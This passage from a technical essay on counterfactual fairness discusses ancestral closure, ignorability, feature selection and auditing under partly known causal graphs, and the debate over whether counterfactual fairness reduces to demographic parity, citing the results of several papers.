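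$$X = F_{A}^{-1}(U)$$

where U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of A, and $F_{A}^{-1}$ returns the value at a given percentile of group A. This equation fits the data on A and X perfectly, and nothing in it causes A. So data on these two variables can never show that A has a hidden common cause with X.

### Whether the protected set must be closed

In a short paragraph of their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual fairness allows a model to use a parent of a protected attribute if that parent is not protected. If this seems counterintuitive, they argue, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the definition. They add that we should typically expect the protected set to be closed under ancestral relationships. In their example, a model that protects race but not the mother's race can discriminate on the mother's race.

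Fawkes and colleagues describe this paragraph as an explicit requirement. They argue, as in the example, that without closure a model could discriminate on the basis of whatever causes the sensitive attribute. They observe that most of the graphs they can find in the literature satisfy closure, and they assume it throughout their own paper.

Silva replies that closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". An analyst who has seen the causal graph may add some ancestors of A to the protected set, some variables that are not ancestors, or nothing. Silva regards this choice as a value judgement that nobody should leave to an automated procedure. Silva also thinks the graphs in the literature are not good evidence that closure is required, because the papers were introducing new concepts and kept their examples simple.

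Silva says that the authors added the paragraph after a discussion with reviewers at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, where they first submitted the paper. Silva takes responsibility for the paragraph's confusing presentation, and says that its heading, "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", should have made clear that counterfactual fairness allows a model to use ancestors of A. According to Silva, the confusion also led to a mistake in *Causal Fairness Analysis*.

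Silva is right about the wording. "Typically we should expect" is not a requirement, and the paragraph begins with the statement that the definition permits what closure would forbid. A strict rule would also have strange results. If disability is protected and some people became disabled through accidents at work, their occupation is an ancestor of their disability. Closure would then make occupation protected too, and an employer could no longer use an applicant's job history in the ordinary way.

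*Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a hypothetical lawsuit over predictions of reoffending in Broward County, in which a court makes the judgement one variable at a time. Age and gender are both associated with race in the data, though race affects neither. Together they produce a spurious effect of 4.3 (±0.9) percentage points between white and non-white defendants. The judge rules that the court may use age but not gender, so the data scientists have to work out how much of the spurious effect comes from each. If both variables are ancestors of race, closure would not allow this ruling, because it would protect both.

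Still, Fawkes and colleagues raise a serious concern. If closure is optional, a model can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still have the gap of 8 against 2, and whoever left birthplace out of the protected set needs to explain why that gap is acceptable. Fawkes and colleagues also use closure, in their broad sense, to derive a much stronger claim about people, and that derivation fails if A has unprotected causes.

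### Ignorability

The stronger claim is called ignorability. Write X(a) for the features a person would have if their sensitive attribute were set to a. Ignorability means that X(a) is statistically independent of A, the attribute the person actually has, for every value a. It follows from two assumptions, that nothing in the model causes A and that A's noise term is independent of all the others:

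1. Because A has no causes in the model, its value depends only on its own noise term, $U_A$.
2. Setting A to a and running the other equations forward gives $X(a) = f(a, U_X)$, where $U_X$ stands for all the noise terms except $U_A$. The value a is now a constant, so the only thing that varies from person to person is $U_X$.
3. $U_A$ and $U_X$ are independent. A is a function of the first and X(a) is a function of the second, so A and X(a) are independent too.

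The noise terms in $U_X$ don't have to be independent of each other. This is why the additive law school model still implies ignorability, even though it allows the errors in GPA and LSAT to be correlated.

For any two groups a and a′, ignorability gives

$$P(X(a) = x \mid A = a') = P(X(a) = x \mid A = a) = P(X = x \mid A = a)$$

The first equality is ignorability. The second holds because setting A to a changes nothing for people who already have that value. Together they connect the unobservable features one group would have had with the other group's attribute value to the features the other group actually has.

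If sex has no ancestors in the causal graph, the men in the data, had they been women, would look like the women in the data. For the law school, this means that if every male applicant had been born female, their GPAs and LSAT scores would have had the same distribution as those of the real female applicants. The assumption also implies that they would all still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, which is doubtful if society discourages women from careers in law.

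Ignorability is a claim about groups. It doesn't determine what record a particular man would have had as a woman, so it can't by itself determine whether a prediction is fair to him. It also allows men and women to differ. If women in the data have lower scores on average, ignorability implies that the men would have had lower scores on average if they had been women, so the entire difference between the groups counts as an effect of sex.

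The birthplace example shows how ignorability fails when A has a cause. Religion has no effect on the test score T, so people with religion 0 would have had the same scores with religion 1. Since e averages 0, their average would still have been 2, but the people who actually have religion 1 average 8.

Fawkes and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true counterfactuals satisfy ignorability, then some model with independent noise and a parentless A reproduces them exactly. In their construction, each person's noise is a list of the features that person would have under every value of A, and the equation for X returns the entry for their actual A. Assuming such a model is therefore no weaker than assuming ignorability, even though a missing arrow in the graph can look like a minor assumption.

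### Where ignorability is plausible

Ignorability is familiar from randomised trials. When a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the untreated patients would on average have responded to it as the treated patients did, because the toss is unrelated to anyone's health. Researchers can therefore estimate the drug's effect by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's. Nobody randomises sex or race, so the assumption needs another justification in fairness problems.

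Birth sex is close to random, so Fawkes and colleagues treat a whole national population as a loose equivalent of a large randomized trial, while noting that this is an approximation. But a dataset usually includes only part of a population, and how people came to be in it can violate ignorability even for sex.

Some researchers don't accept ignorability for race in any population. In the United States, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything researchers measure later in the child's life. Protecting the parents' race as well, as closure would suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because the parents' race is correlated with the same features one generation earlier. Adding the grandparents' race moves the problem back another generation. An analyst can therefore keep adding recorded ancestors to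 the protected set and still have hidden common causes.

Data can contradict ignorability. If A does not affect a variable, then the variable has the same value whatever A is set to, and ignorability implies that it is independent of A. Religion doesn't affect birthplace, so the association between them is enough to reject ignorability for any set of features that includes birthplace. Ignorability also implies that the spurious effect is zero, so the spurious effect of 4.3 points in the Broward County data is evidence against ignorability for race among those defendants.

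## Choosing features when the causal graph is only partly known

A predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, but to apply this rule an analyst has to know which variables descend from A. Experts can rarely draw the whole graph with confidence, and there are too many possible graphs to check by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* counts about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables. Causal discovery algorithms narrow the choice to graphs that fit a dataset, but they usually return several, which may differ in which variables descend from A.

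### Why the data leave several graphs

Suppose A is disability, B is how much a person exercises and C is their weight. All three are correlated, but disability and weight are independent among people who exercise the same amount. Three causal graphs fit this pattern:

| Graph | Meaning | Descendants of A |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Disability affects exercise, which affects weight | B and C |
| A ← B ← C | Weight affects exercise, which affects disability | none |
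| A ← B → C | Exercise affects both disability and weight | none |

Each graph implies the same independence, so more data on these variables would not show which one is correct. A fourth graph, A → B ← C, does not fit. If disability and weight were separate causes of exercise, they would be independent in the whole population but correlated among people who exercise the same amount. For someone who hardly exercises, for example, a low weight would make disability a more likely explanation.

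The fourth graph contains a v-structure, in which two arrows meet at one variable and come from variables with no edge between them. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites Pearl's result that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A CPDAG represents all the graphs that share these. It has an arrow wherever the edge has the same direction in all of them and an undirected edge wherever the direction differs. The CPDAG in the example is A − B − C.

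Learning a CPDAG from data usually requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes, that the way people were selected into the data does not distort the correlations, and that faithfulness holds, meaning that no independence results from causal effects cancelling out. If disability reduced exercise by one route and increased it equally by another, the algorithm might find no correlation and leave out an edge that belongs in the graph.

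An analyst may also know the direction of some edges. If A → B is known, then B − C must become B → C, because an arrow from C to B would create a v-structure that the data have ruled out. This is the first of four rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995 for finding the edge directions that follow from known ones. The other three prevent cycles. When the rules yield no more arrows, the result is an MPDAG, which represents the graphs in the original set that agree with the background knowledge.

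### How to tell what A affects

In their 2022 paper on partly known graphs, Zuo and colleagues sort the other variables by what the remaining graphs have in common:

- *Definite descendants* descend from A in every graph in the set.
- *Definite non-descendants* descend from A in none of them.
- *Possible descendants* descend from A in some of the graphs but not in others.

Exercise and weight are both possible descendants of disability in the example.

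Zuo and colleagues propose two rules for choosing features. The Fair model uses only definite non-descendants, so it is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the set is true. FairRelax also uses the possible descendants, which makes it more accurate but risks some unfairness. In the example, Fair has no features, while FairRelax uses both exercise and weight. FairRelax is fair if either of the last two graphs in the table is true, but may not be if the first one is.

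Listing every graph in the set would be a slow way to classify the variables, because the set can be enormous. Zuo and colleagues instead extend to MPDAGs a criterion that other researchers had proved for CPDAGs. To classify a variable W:

1. Find the paths from A to W that could be causal, meaning that no arrow on them points back towards A.
2. Keep only the paths without shortcuts, where no edge joins two variables that are not next to each other on the path.
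3. Collect the variable that comes straight after A on each of these paths. These variables form the critical set.
4. If the critical set is empty, W is a definite non-descendant. If A has an arrow into the critical set, or if two members of the set have no edge between them, W is a definite descendant. Otherwise W is a possible descendant.

This works because an arrow out of A forces every later edge on such a path to point the same way. Suppose a path runs A, B, D, W and has no shortcuts. If A → B, then Meek's first rule gives B → D, since A and D have no edge between them, and then D → W. So W descends from A whenever A causes at least one member of the critical set. W is a non-descendant only if every member causes A. If two members have no edge between them, they cannot both cause A, because they would form a v-structure that would have been detectable from the data. A must therefore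 cause at least one of them in every graph. Zuo and colleagues prove that if all the members have edges to each other, then all of them cause A in some graph in the set, and W is not a descendant in that graph.

For example, suppose A has undirected edges to B and C, which have no edge between them, and both B and C have arrows into D. Three graphs are possible: B ← A → C, B → A → C, and C → A → B. B and C each descend from A in two of these graphs, so they are only possible descendants. D descends from A in all three. We can establish this from the criterion without listing the graphs, because the critical set for D is {B, C}, and B and C have no edge between them.

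This example also shows a weakness of FairRelax. It would use both B and C because neither is certain to descend from A. But at least one of them does in every graph, so FairRelax would certainly use a descendant of A, although nobody could tell which one.

Zuo and colleagues find the critical set with a breadth-first search, which explores all paths from A one step at a time. The search never follows an arrow backwards, and it never moves to another neighbour of A, since that would create a shortcut. When a path reaches W, the search adds the path's first variable after A to the critical set and stops following other paths that begin with that variable. Zuo and colleagues prove that the search can ignore most other shortcuts without changing the result. In the worst case, the search time for one W is proportional to the number of edges in the graph times the number of A's neighbours that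 are not known causes of A.

### What the root-node assumption adds

Zuo and colleagues prove that if A is a root node, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A, even if many edges elsewhere in the graph are still undirected.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the criterion. Suppose W might descend from A. Then some path without shortcuts leads from A to W, and none of its arrows points back toward A. Since nothing causes A, the first edge must point away from A. Meek's first rule then directs each later edge toward W, so W certainly descends from A. An analyst can therefore find all of A's descendants with a single search along the arrows, and every variable the search doesn't reach is safe to use.

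Of the three graphs that the chain A − B − C can represent, only A → B → C has A as its root. If A were sex instead of disability, the analyst could rule out the other two, and B and C would both be definite descendants of A.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that under this assumption one can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the true graph were fully known. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that the assumption makes more features available. Fair had no features in the chain before the assumption, and it has none afterwards. In any CPDAG in which no arrow points into A, the assumption likewise leaves Fair's features unchanged. A variable that descends from A in none of the graphs still descends from A in none after the analyst discards those where A has a cause. The proof shows that any variable that descends from A in only some of the original graphs becomes a definite descendant. Fair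 already excluded these variables when they were possible descendants.

Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, study background knowledge that puts variables into ordered tiers, such as the waves of a long-running survey, where later tiers cannot cause earlier ones. They prove that Meek's first rule finds every further arrow that follows from this kind of knowledge. Assuming that A is a root node is a simple case, with A alone in the first tier and everything else in the second, so no other rule is needed here.

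The assumption guarantees that every feature Fair excludes is a real descendant of A, so even someone who knew the true graph could not add any more non-descendants. Without the assumption, Fair might discard useful features that A does not affect. The assumption changes FairRelax much more, because FairRelax loses all its doubtful features and becomes identical to Fair. The guarantee covers only the choice of non-descendants. A method that estimates the noise terms can still extract something useful from a descendant, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, but it needs assumptions about the equations as well as the graph.

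### When the data put an arrow into A

A discovery algorithm may also return a graph with an arrow pointing into A. Suppose A is disability, and age and dangerous work both cause it but are unrelated in the population. Among disabled people, the younger ones will then be more likely to have done dangerous work. The algorithm finds that the two variables are independent overall but dependent once A is known, so it draws arrows from both into A. No graph with the same edges and A as a root can fit this pattern, because if A caused both variables, they would normally be correlated in the whole population.

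The no-ancestor assumption seems false for disability. Fair is still fair in that case, because a cause of the sensitive attribute A is a non-descendant of A, and the model may use it. But the analyst may not be able to tell whether every variable is a descendant of A. For example, suppose two independent factors each affect both religion and choice of school, and an edge also connects religion and school. Both directions of that edge fit the data, so school is only a possible descendant of religion.

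If a learned graph contains an arrow from study time to sex, the analyst knows that the arrow is wrong. A hidden common cause, a selected sample, or a chance error in one of the independence tests may have produced it. Bang and Didelez mention such test errors as a way for background knowledge to conflict with a learned graph. The arrow is dangerous because the algorithm classes study time as a cause of sex, and therefore as a definite non-descendant. If sex actually affects study time, Fair will use a feature that it should have excluded.

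### What the two rules cost in accuracy

Zuo and colleagues tested both rules on random graphs of four sizes, from 10 variables with 20 arrows to 40 variables with 80 arrows. They generated 100 graphs of each size, picked the sensitive attribute and the outcome at random, and produced 1,000 records from linear equations. In the main experiment they derived each CPDAG from the true graph instead of learning it from the records, and then revealed the direction of some of its undirected edges. They measured unfairness as the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. With 10 variables the results were:

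| Model | Features | Unfairness | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Unaware | everything except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| FairRelax | definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Oracle | non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Fair | definite non-descendants | 0 | 1.137 |

Fair's error is 83% higher than the Full model's, which is a large loss of accuracy. Most of the increase comes from excluding every descendant of A, since even the Oracle model, which uses the true graph, has an error of 1.065. Not knowing the graph accounts for only about a seventh of Fair's extra error at this size, and about two-fifths at 30 variables, where the share is largest. The results behind these averages also vary widely between graphs. In about 10 of the 100, almost every variable descended from A, so the fair models had very little to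 use.

How much the prediction error rises when the Fair model replaces the Full model depends heavily on the data. When Zuo and colleagues repeated the experiment with nonlinear equations, the errors at 10 variables were 4.033 for Full and 4.101 for Fair, a difference of less than 2%.

Fair's perfect score in the main experiment follows from the lemma about non-descendants, because the CPDAG was correct by design. In practice, an analyst would have to learn the CPDAG from the records, and in an appendix Zuo and colleagues did this with a standard algorithm, greedy equivalence search. With 10 variables, Fair's unfairness was then 0.079 and FairRelax's was 0.084, so Fair lost most of its advantage. FairRelax's unfairness had more than tripled from 0.023, although Zuo and colleagues say that learning the graph makes little difference to it. Both rules remained much fairer than the Full model,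 at 0.264, but Fair's guarantee depends on the learned graph being correct.

FairRelax became fairer with more background knowledge. In another experiment with 10 variables, its unfairness was 0.075 when Zuo and colleagues revealed the true direction of 10% of the undirected edges, 0.018 when they revealed 60%, and zero when they revealed all of them.

They also applied the method to the records of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and the average of three mathematics grades as the outcome. They learned a CPDAG, added the knowledge that age affects which school a student attends and whether the student gets extra support, and assumed that sex is a root node. In the resulting graph, sex had four descendants: study time, going out with friends, and alcohol consumption on weekdays and at weekends. Fair and FairRelax both used all the features except these four.

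The error was 3.49 for the Full model and 3.509 for the Fair model, an increase of about 0.5%. Measured unfairness fell from 0.761 to zero. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging because the grades are real. The zero is less informative because it was guaranteed. Zuo and colleagues computed the counterfactuals from a graph in the learned set, and none of the Fair model's features descend from sex in any of those graphs. With only 395 students, the algorithm could easily miss a weak effect of sex on some other feature. The Fair model would then use that feature, and this test would not detect the mistake.

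### Keeping every feature and bounding the violation

Because much of the loss comes from discarding descendants, some researchers keep them and try to limit the resulting unfairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues start with a model that uses all the features, calculate how unfair it could be under any graph the CPDAG allows, and then adjust its decisions.

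The method describes a person by a chosen set of features, called the context, which can include everything known about the person or just a few facts. If the sensitive attribute A cannot affect any feature in the context, the counterfactual distribution of the model's decisions is identifiable, so it can be computed exactly. If A might affect some of these features, the method computes the result for each possible set of descendants of A in the context and takes the lowest and highest values as bounds. If it is unclear whether A affects k of the features, there are at most 2ᵏ such sets, usually far fewer than the number of possible graphs.

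The algorithm uses the edges around the sensitive attribute A and some independence tests to find the features that may or may not be descendants of A, without learning the rest of the graph. If a variable is independent of A once A's known causes are held fixed, it is a non-descendant. If it still depends on A no matter which of A's undirected neighbours are also treated as causes and held fixed, it is a definite descendant. Any other variable is a possible descendant.

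In a test on synthetic data, the bounds contained the true violation in all four contexts that Su and colleagues report, but they were wide. In one context, the true violation was 0.211 and the bounds ran from −0.023 to 0.232. Three of the four intervals included zero, so an auditor who saw only the bounds could not have told whether the model was unfair to people in those three contexts.

Wide bounds are less of a problem when the aim is to build a fair model, because it can guard against the worst case. Su and colleagues replace some of the original model's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to lose as little accuracy as possible while keeping the worst-case violation within 0.05. They compared the result with Fair and FairRelax on the income data about American adults, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on the COMPAS data about reoffending, with race:

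| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.787 | 0.193 | 0.683 | 0.232 |
| FairRelax | 0.712 | 0.116 | 0.632 | 0.203 |
| Fair | 0.704 | 0.097 | 0.631 | 0.188 |
| Bounded violation | 0.753 | 0.043 | 0.652 | 0.048 |

On the Adult data, the new method lost 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, less than half of what Fair lost, and was also fairer by this measure. Fair would have scored zero if all its features had been true non-descendants, so the graph it used presumably misclassified some of them.

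Nobody knows the true causal graph for these datasets, so Su and colleagues learned a CPDAG, deleted every arrow that pointed into the sensitive attribute, and drew one graph at random from what remained to serve as the truth. That graph contains any mistake that all the learned graphs share, so the results do not show how well the method works when there are such mistakes.

They justify deleting the arrows by noting that other recorded features do not affect gender or race. But the algorithm drew each arrow because it found a dependence between that feature and the sensitive attribute. If education can't cause sex, the dependence must have another source, and an obvious candidate is that sex affects education. Deleting the arrow instead of reversing it rules out that possibility too, and may make a real descendant of the sensitive attribute look like a safe feature.

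The deletion also applies the no-ancestor assumption only partly, because Su and colleagues mention removing directed edges but not what happens to undirected ones. If nothing causes sex, every undirected edge at sex should point outwards, and the root-node result would then establish which features descend from it. The remaining uncertainty for their bounds to handle would mostly be about the counterfactual values of those features.

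### Auditing a model under many graphs

An auditor checking whether an existing model is fair faces the same uncertainty about the graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, published in January 2026, proposes a way to measure it. The auditor resamples the dataset many times, learns a CPDAG from each sample, and lists all the graphs each CPDAG allows. For each graph, the auditor fits a set of equations, computes each person's counterfactual record, and counts how often the model's decision changes. If this frequency varies a lot from graph to graph, the audit is unreliable.

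The paper's synthetic experiment had three variables, a sensitive attribute A and two features. With no background knowledge, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs. Requiring that nothing cause A cut this to 109, or one in three, the same proportion as in the chain A − B − C. The paper audits a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on these data, with similar results for each. Without the requirement, changing A from 0 to 1 turned an average of 20.5% of the logistic regression's negative predictions positive, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60%. With the requirement, the average was 57.9%, with an interval from 50% to 67%. The first average mixes graphs in which A has a large effect with graphs in which it has none, so it is not a good estimate for either.

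The paper also audits three classifiers trained on the COMPAS data without race as an input. In the constrained version, race, age and sex come before everything else and have no edges between them. Of the white defendants whom a random forest predicted would not reoffend, 42.2% (interval 41.7% to 42.3%) would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been African-American. For logistic regression the figure was 26.5% (interval 24.5% to 29.1%).

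These narrow intervals reflect only how little the answer varies among graphs that obey the same constraints, not the chance that a constraint is wrong. The constraints exclude any edge between race and age or sex, although age and sex are both associated with race among defendants in Broward County, where the data come from. The analysis also assumes linear equations and no hidden common causes in every graph.

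On the Adult data, the assumption about ancestors changed the audit's result. Without any constraints, the audit pointed to no discrimination, with high uncertainty. When sex, race, age and native country had to come first in the causal graph, it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. But the constraints also made the learned graphs disagree more. The paper measures disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if an edge is always present or always absent across the graphs and 1 if it appears in half of them. Average entropy over all edges rose from 0.50 to 0.67. The paper suggests that such a rise can mean the data do not support a constraint, but for this dataset it offers another explanation, that the constraints removed unrealistic arrows that had appeared consistently across the graphs. The second explanation is more convincing for sex, since a person's occupation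 can't cause their sex.

### Asking for fairness on average

A weaker requirement is easier to check with a partial graph. Interventional fairness requires that

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(A = a)) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(A = a'))$$

where do(A = a) means setting everyone's A to a. The predictions must have the same distribution over the whole population in both cases, but individual predictions may change. The hidden-coin model from earlier passes this test. In return, an analyst needs no noise terms and no equations for individuals.

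Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, train a model on all the features and penalize the difference between the two distributions. They show that the data and an MPDAG determine these distributions if and only if no undirected edge touches A. Some versions of the requirement also hold certain legitimate features fixed, such as strength for a construction job. In that case, there must also be no undirected edges between those features and the remaining ones. In the chain A − B − C, the condition fails because the edge between A and B is undirected. If A is a root node, all its edges point outwards, so the condition on A always holds.

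The penalty can work even when feature selection leaves no usable features. In the graph that Zuo, Li and colleagues used for a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute, every other variable was a descendant of age. Fair therefore had no features to use and could not have made a useful prediction, but the penalised model could still trade some accuracy for fairness.

Li and colleagues drop the requirement that the directions of A's edges be known. They list the sets of variables that could be the causes of A, estimate A's effect on the predictions under each, and penalise the largest estimate. This suits attributes that can have causes, such as disability, which they tested on data from 32,593 Open University students. Their measure of unfairness fell from 0.088 for a model with all the features to 0.024, and prediction error also fell slightly. Just leaving out disability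 reduced unfairness to 0.031, so the method added little there. In their synthetic data, unfairness increased with the number of causes of A, from 0.035 with none to 0.096 with two and 0.103 with four.

Each of these methods still needs a learned graph, and learning one takes more independence tests as the number of variables grows, so errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by learning a graph over groups of variables instead of single ones. In synthetic linear data with 45 variables in 15 groups, its average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 for the method of Zuo, Li and colleagues and 0.052 for that of Li and colleagues. The analyst must choose the groups so that no cycle of arrows runs between them. Like the two earlier methods, Chikahara's assumes that no hidden factor causes two of the features.

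## How counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity and other group measures

An auditor can check demographic parity without a causal graph, by comparing the predictions that each group receives. Parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, so checking the latter still requires learning a graph, estimating noise terms and working out what a person's record would have been if their sensitive attribute A had been different. Counterfactual fairness does imply parity if nothing causes A and the noise terms are independent.

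### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity on the data that the model fits. If A is sex, the proof goes from the men's predictions to the women's:

1. The men's actual predictions are the ones they get when we set their sex to male, since that changes nothing for them.
2. By ignorability, if we set the women's sex to male too, their predictions will have the same distribution as the men's.
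3. By counterfactual fairness, setting a woman's sex to male doesn't change the distribution of her prediction. This holds for women with any given features, so it also holds for all the women together.
4. The women's actual predictions therefore have the same distribution as the men's.

In the earlier example where X = 2A + e, the fair model 0.5e satisfies parity because e is independent of A. The unfair model 0.5X gives people with A = 1 predictions that are 1 higher on average.

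This proof doesn't require the causal model to be true. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under a badly wrong model still satisfies demographic parity, as long as the model belongs to this class and fits the data. Fawkes and colleagues argue that in many settings parity is all such a method achieves.

The result also gives auditors a test. If a predictor violates parity, it isn't counterfactually fair under any model of this class that fits the data. The unfair predictor described earlier fails this test. It estimates K from a test score, as X/2 in one group and as X/4 in the other, whose scores are noisier. The estimates average 0 in both groups, but their variance is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A school that admitted everyone with an estimate above 1 would therefore take 7.9% of the first group and 2.3% of the second.

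Kusner and colleagues show in an appendix to their 2017 paper that demographic parity follows if A and X determine the noise terms that the predictor uses, and the predictor's other inputs are independent of A given those terms. Here A and X do not determine K.

Without ignorability, the implication can fail, as it did in the birthplace example. Silva adds that path-dependent versions of counterfactual fairness, which allow some of A's effects, have no simple connection to demographic parity either.

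### The claim that the two are basically equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, independently prove the same implication and then argue for the converse. They show how to turn any predictor that satisfies parity into one that they call counterfactually fair, without changing its predictions. They declare the predictor's output to be an estimate of the hidden variable U and define a new predictor that returns U. Parity makes this U independent of A, as a background variable should be. Since the new predictor returns U, changing A while holding U fixed does not change the prediction.

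Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem covers the case where the analyst has only a predictor and may choose any causal model that suits it. They conclude that the two standards are basically equivalent across a population. If so, a law school could skip causal modelling and adjust its predictions until they satisfy demographic parity.

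They propose two ways to do this, both based on an ordinary regression on all the variables. Listing 1 measures how many standard deviations an applicant's prediction lies above or below the group's average, then places the applicant at the same distance from the whole population's average. Listing 2 does the same with percentiles. They compared both with versions of the three levels from Kusner and colleagues on the law school data. They checked parity with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions and compares the average rank in each group. A tiny p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between groups.

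| Method | Error (RMSE) | p-value of the parity test |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| "Level 1" (GPA and LSAT only) | 0.933 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Level 2 (estimated knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter say that their simple methods beat all three levels, and they report similar findings on loan data and synthetic health data. But Level 3 was more accurate than either listing, although it clearly failed the parity test. This failure is evidence against its additive causal model, under which the residuals would have the same distribution in every group. The Level 1 row is mislabelled, because a model that uses GPA and LSAT is an example of fairness through unawareness.

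High p-values are also weaker evidence of parity than Rosenblatt and Witter suggest. They take a p-value of 0.951 to mean that Level 2 likely satisfies parity, but it means only that the test found no difference. The test can miss a difference between groups that have the same median but different spreads.

A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes counterfactual fairness instead of measuring it. Levels 2 and 3 get a perfect score because they use only estimated hidden variables. The two listings count as counterfactually fair because of the theorem, so the benchmark can't support the theorem.

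### Silva's counterexample

Silva regards the theorem's proof as circular. Counterfactual fairness depends on what the predictor would output for the record a person would have had if their sensitive attribute had been different. The construction never works out that record. It defines U as the prediction on the actual record and holds U fixed, so the prediction would be the same whatever the world was like.

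Silva's counterexample uses the same setting as the earlier objection to rank matching. A person's potential scores under the two values of A are both standard normal and have correlation ρ. A is independent of the pair, so ignorability holds. A model that uses the score as its prediction satisfies demographic parity, because the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

If ρ = 0.5, the score that someone with A = 0 and X = 1 would have had in the other group has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. The model is not counterfactually fair, because its actual prediction for this person is 1, while the counterfactual prediction averages 0.5 and has about a 28% chance of being below 0, the population average.

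The size of the failure depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Average counterfactual score of someone who scored 1 | Average change in a person's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.13 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.60 |

All the rows produce the same data, even in an experiment that assigns A at random. Parity holds in all of them, but only the first is counterfactually fair. Silva concludes more generally that if a predictor is built only to satisfy parity, an adversary can pick a world that fits the data and in which the predictor is unfair to individuals.

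The converse can hold under strong enough assumptions. Silva considers the additive equation X = A + ε. An analyst who knows nothing about causes and looks for a linear combination of A and X that is independent of A will find some multiple of X − A. Since X − A equals ε, the result is counterfactually fair. This depends on the additive equation, which sets the correlation between a person's potential scores at 1.

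Even then, the restriction to linear predictors matters, because a nonlinear predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose A is 0 or 1, and ε is independent of A and symmetric around 0. A model that predicts ε when A = 0 and −ε when A = 1 satisfies parity, because its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But for someone with ε = 1, changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction from 1 to −1.

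Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people of equal ability, but this result also depends on added assumptions and a less individual standard of fairness.

Some later work still treats the equivalence as established. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites it as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness.

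### Keeping people in the same order

Rosenblatt and Witter also noticed that methods with similar claims to fairness treated individuals very differently. They ranked 40 Black men from the law school data by predicted grade under each method. The full regression and the two listings gave the same order, while the three levels changed it greatly. They propose that a fair algorithm should preserve group ordering, meaning that if one member of a group does better than another under the unfair labels, that person should also do better under the fair predictions. They think this would make fair algorithms more transparent and easier to trust.

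Silva finds the idea potentially interesting but the experiment unsurprising. The listings only rescale the regression's predictions within each group, so they can't change the order within a group. The other methods use different information, and law school grades are hard to predict, so their rankings should differ. Silva took samples of 40 Black students and ranked them by their actual first-year grades and by the regression's predictions. The two rankings agreed poorly, so it is hard to see why a fair method should copy the regression's order in particular.

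The order within a group can reflect discrimination. Suppose two women score 60 and 65, and discrimination lowered the first score by 15 points and the second by 2. Without discrimination, they would have scored 75 and 67. A method that preserves the order within the group still ranks the second woman higher. Demographic parity also doesn't account for how much discrimination each member of a group faced. Zhang and colleagues point out that a university can satisfy it by admitting only the women who faced fewer barriers.

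Preserving order does help if people would keep their rank in the other group. With a single continuous feature, a predictor that satisfies demographic parity and rises with that feature in every group depends only on a person's rank within their group, so it would then be counterfactually fair. Rank matching also needs the untestable assumption that people would keep their rank, which fails in every row of the table above except the first.

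Rosenblatt and Witter use an example to argue that counterfactual fairness and order preservation can conflict. Exactly one of two people is charming, and each is equally likely to be that person. The predictor favours the charming person if they are short and the other person if they are tall. Rosenblatt and Witter count this predictor as counterfactually fair because each person's chance of success is one half at either height. But each person's prediction flips whenever their height changes, so the predictor is counterfactually fair only if the definition concerns averages. Silva objects that the example also depends on a link between the two people, which counterfactual fairness doesn't consider.

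### Equal rates and individual outcomes

Fawkes and Evans show how little equal group rates reveal with an even simpler case, where A and the outcome are both binary and A is the only recorded cause of the outcome. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each group. Either of these worlds would produce that result:

| How an applicant's outcome depends on A | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
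| Approved whatever A is | 50% | 0% |
| Rejected whatever A is | 50% | 0% |
| Approved only if A = 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Approved only if A = 1 | 0% | 50% |

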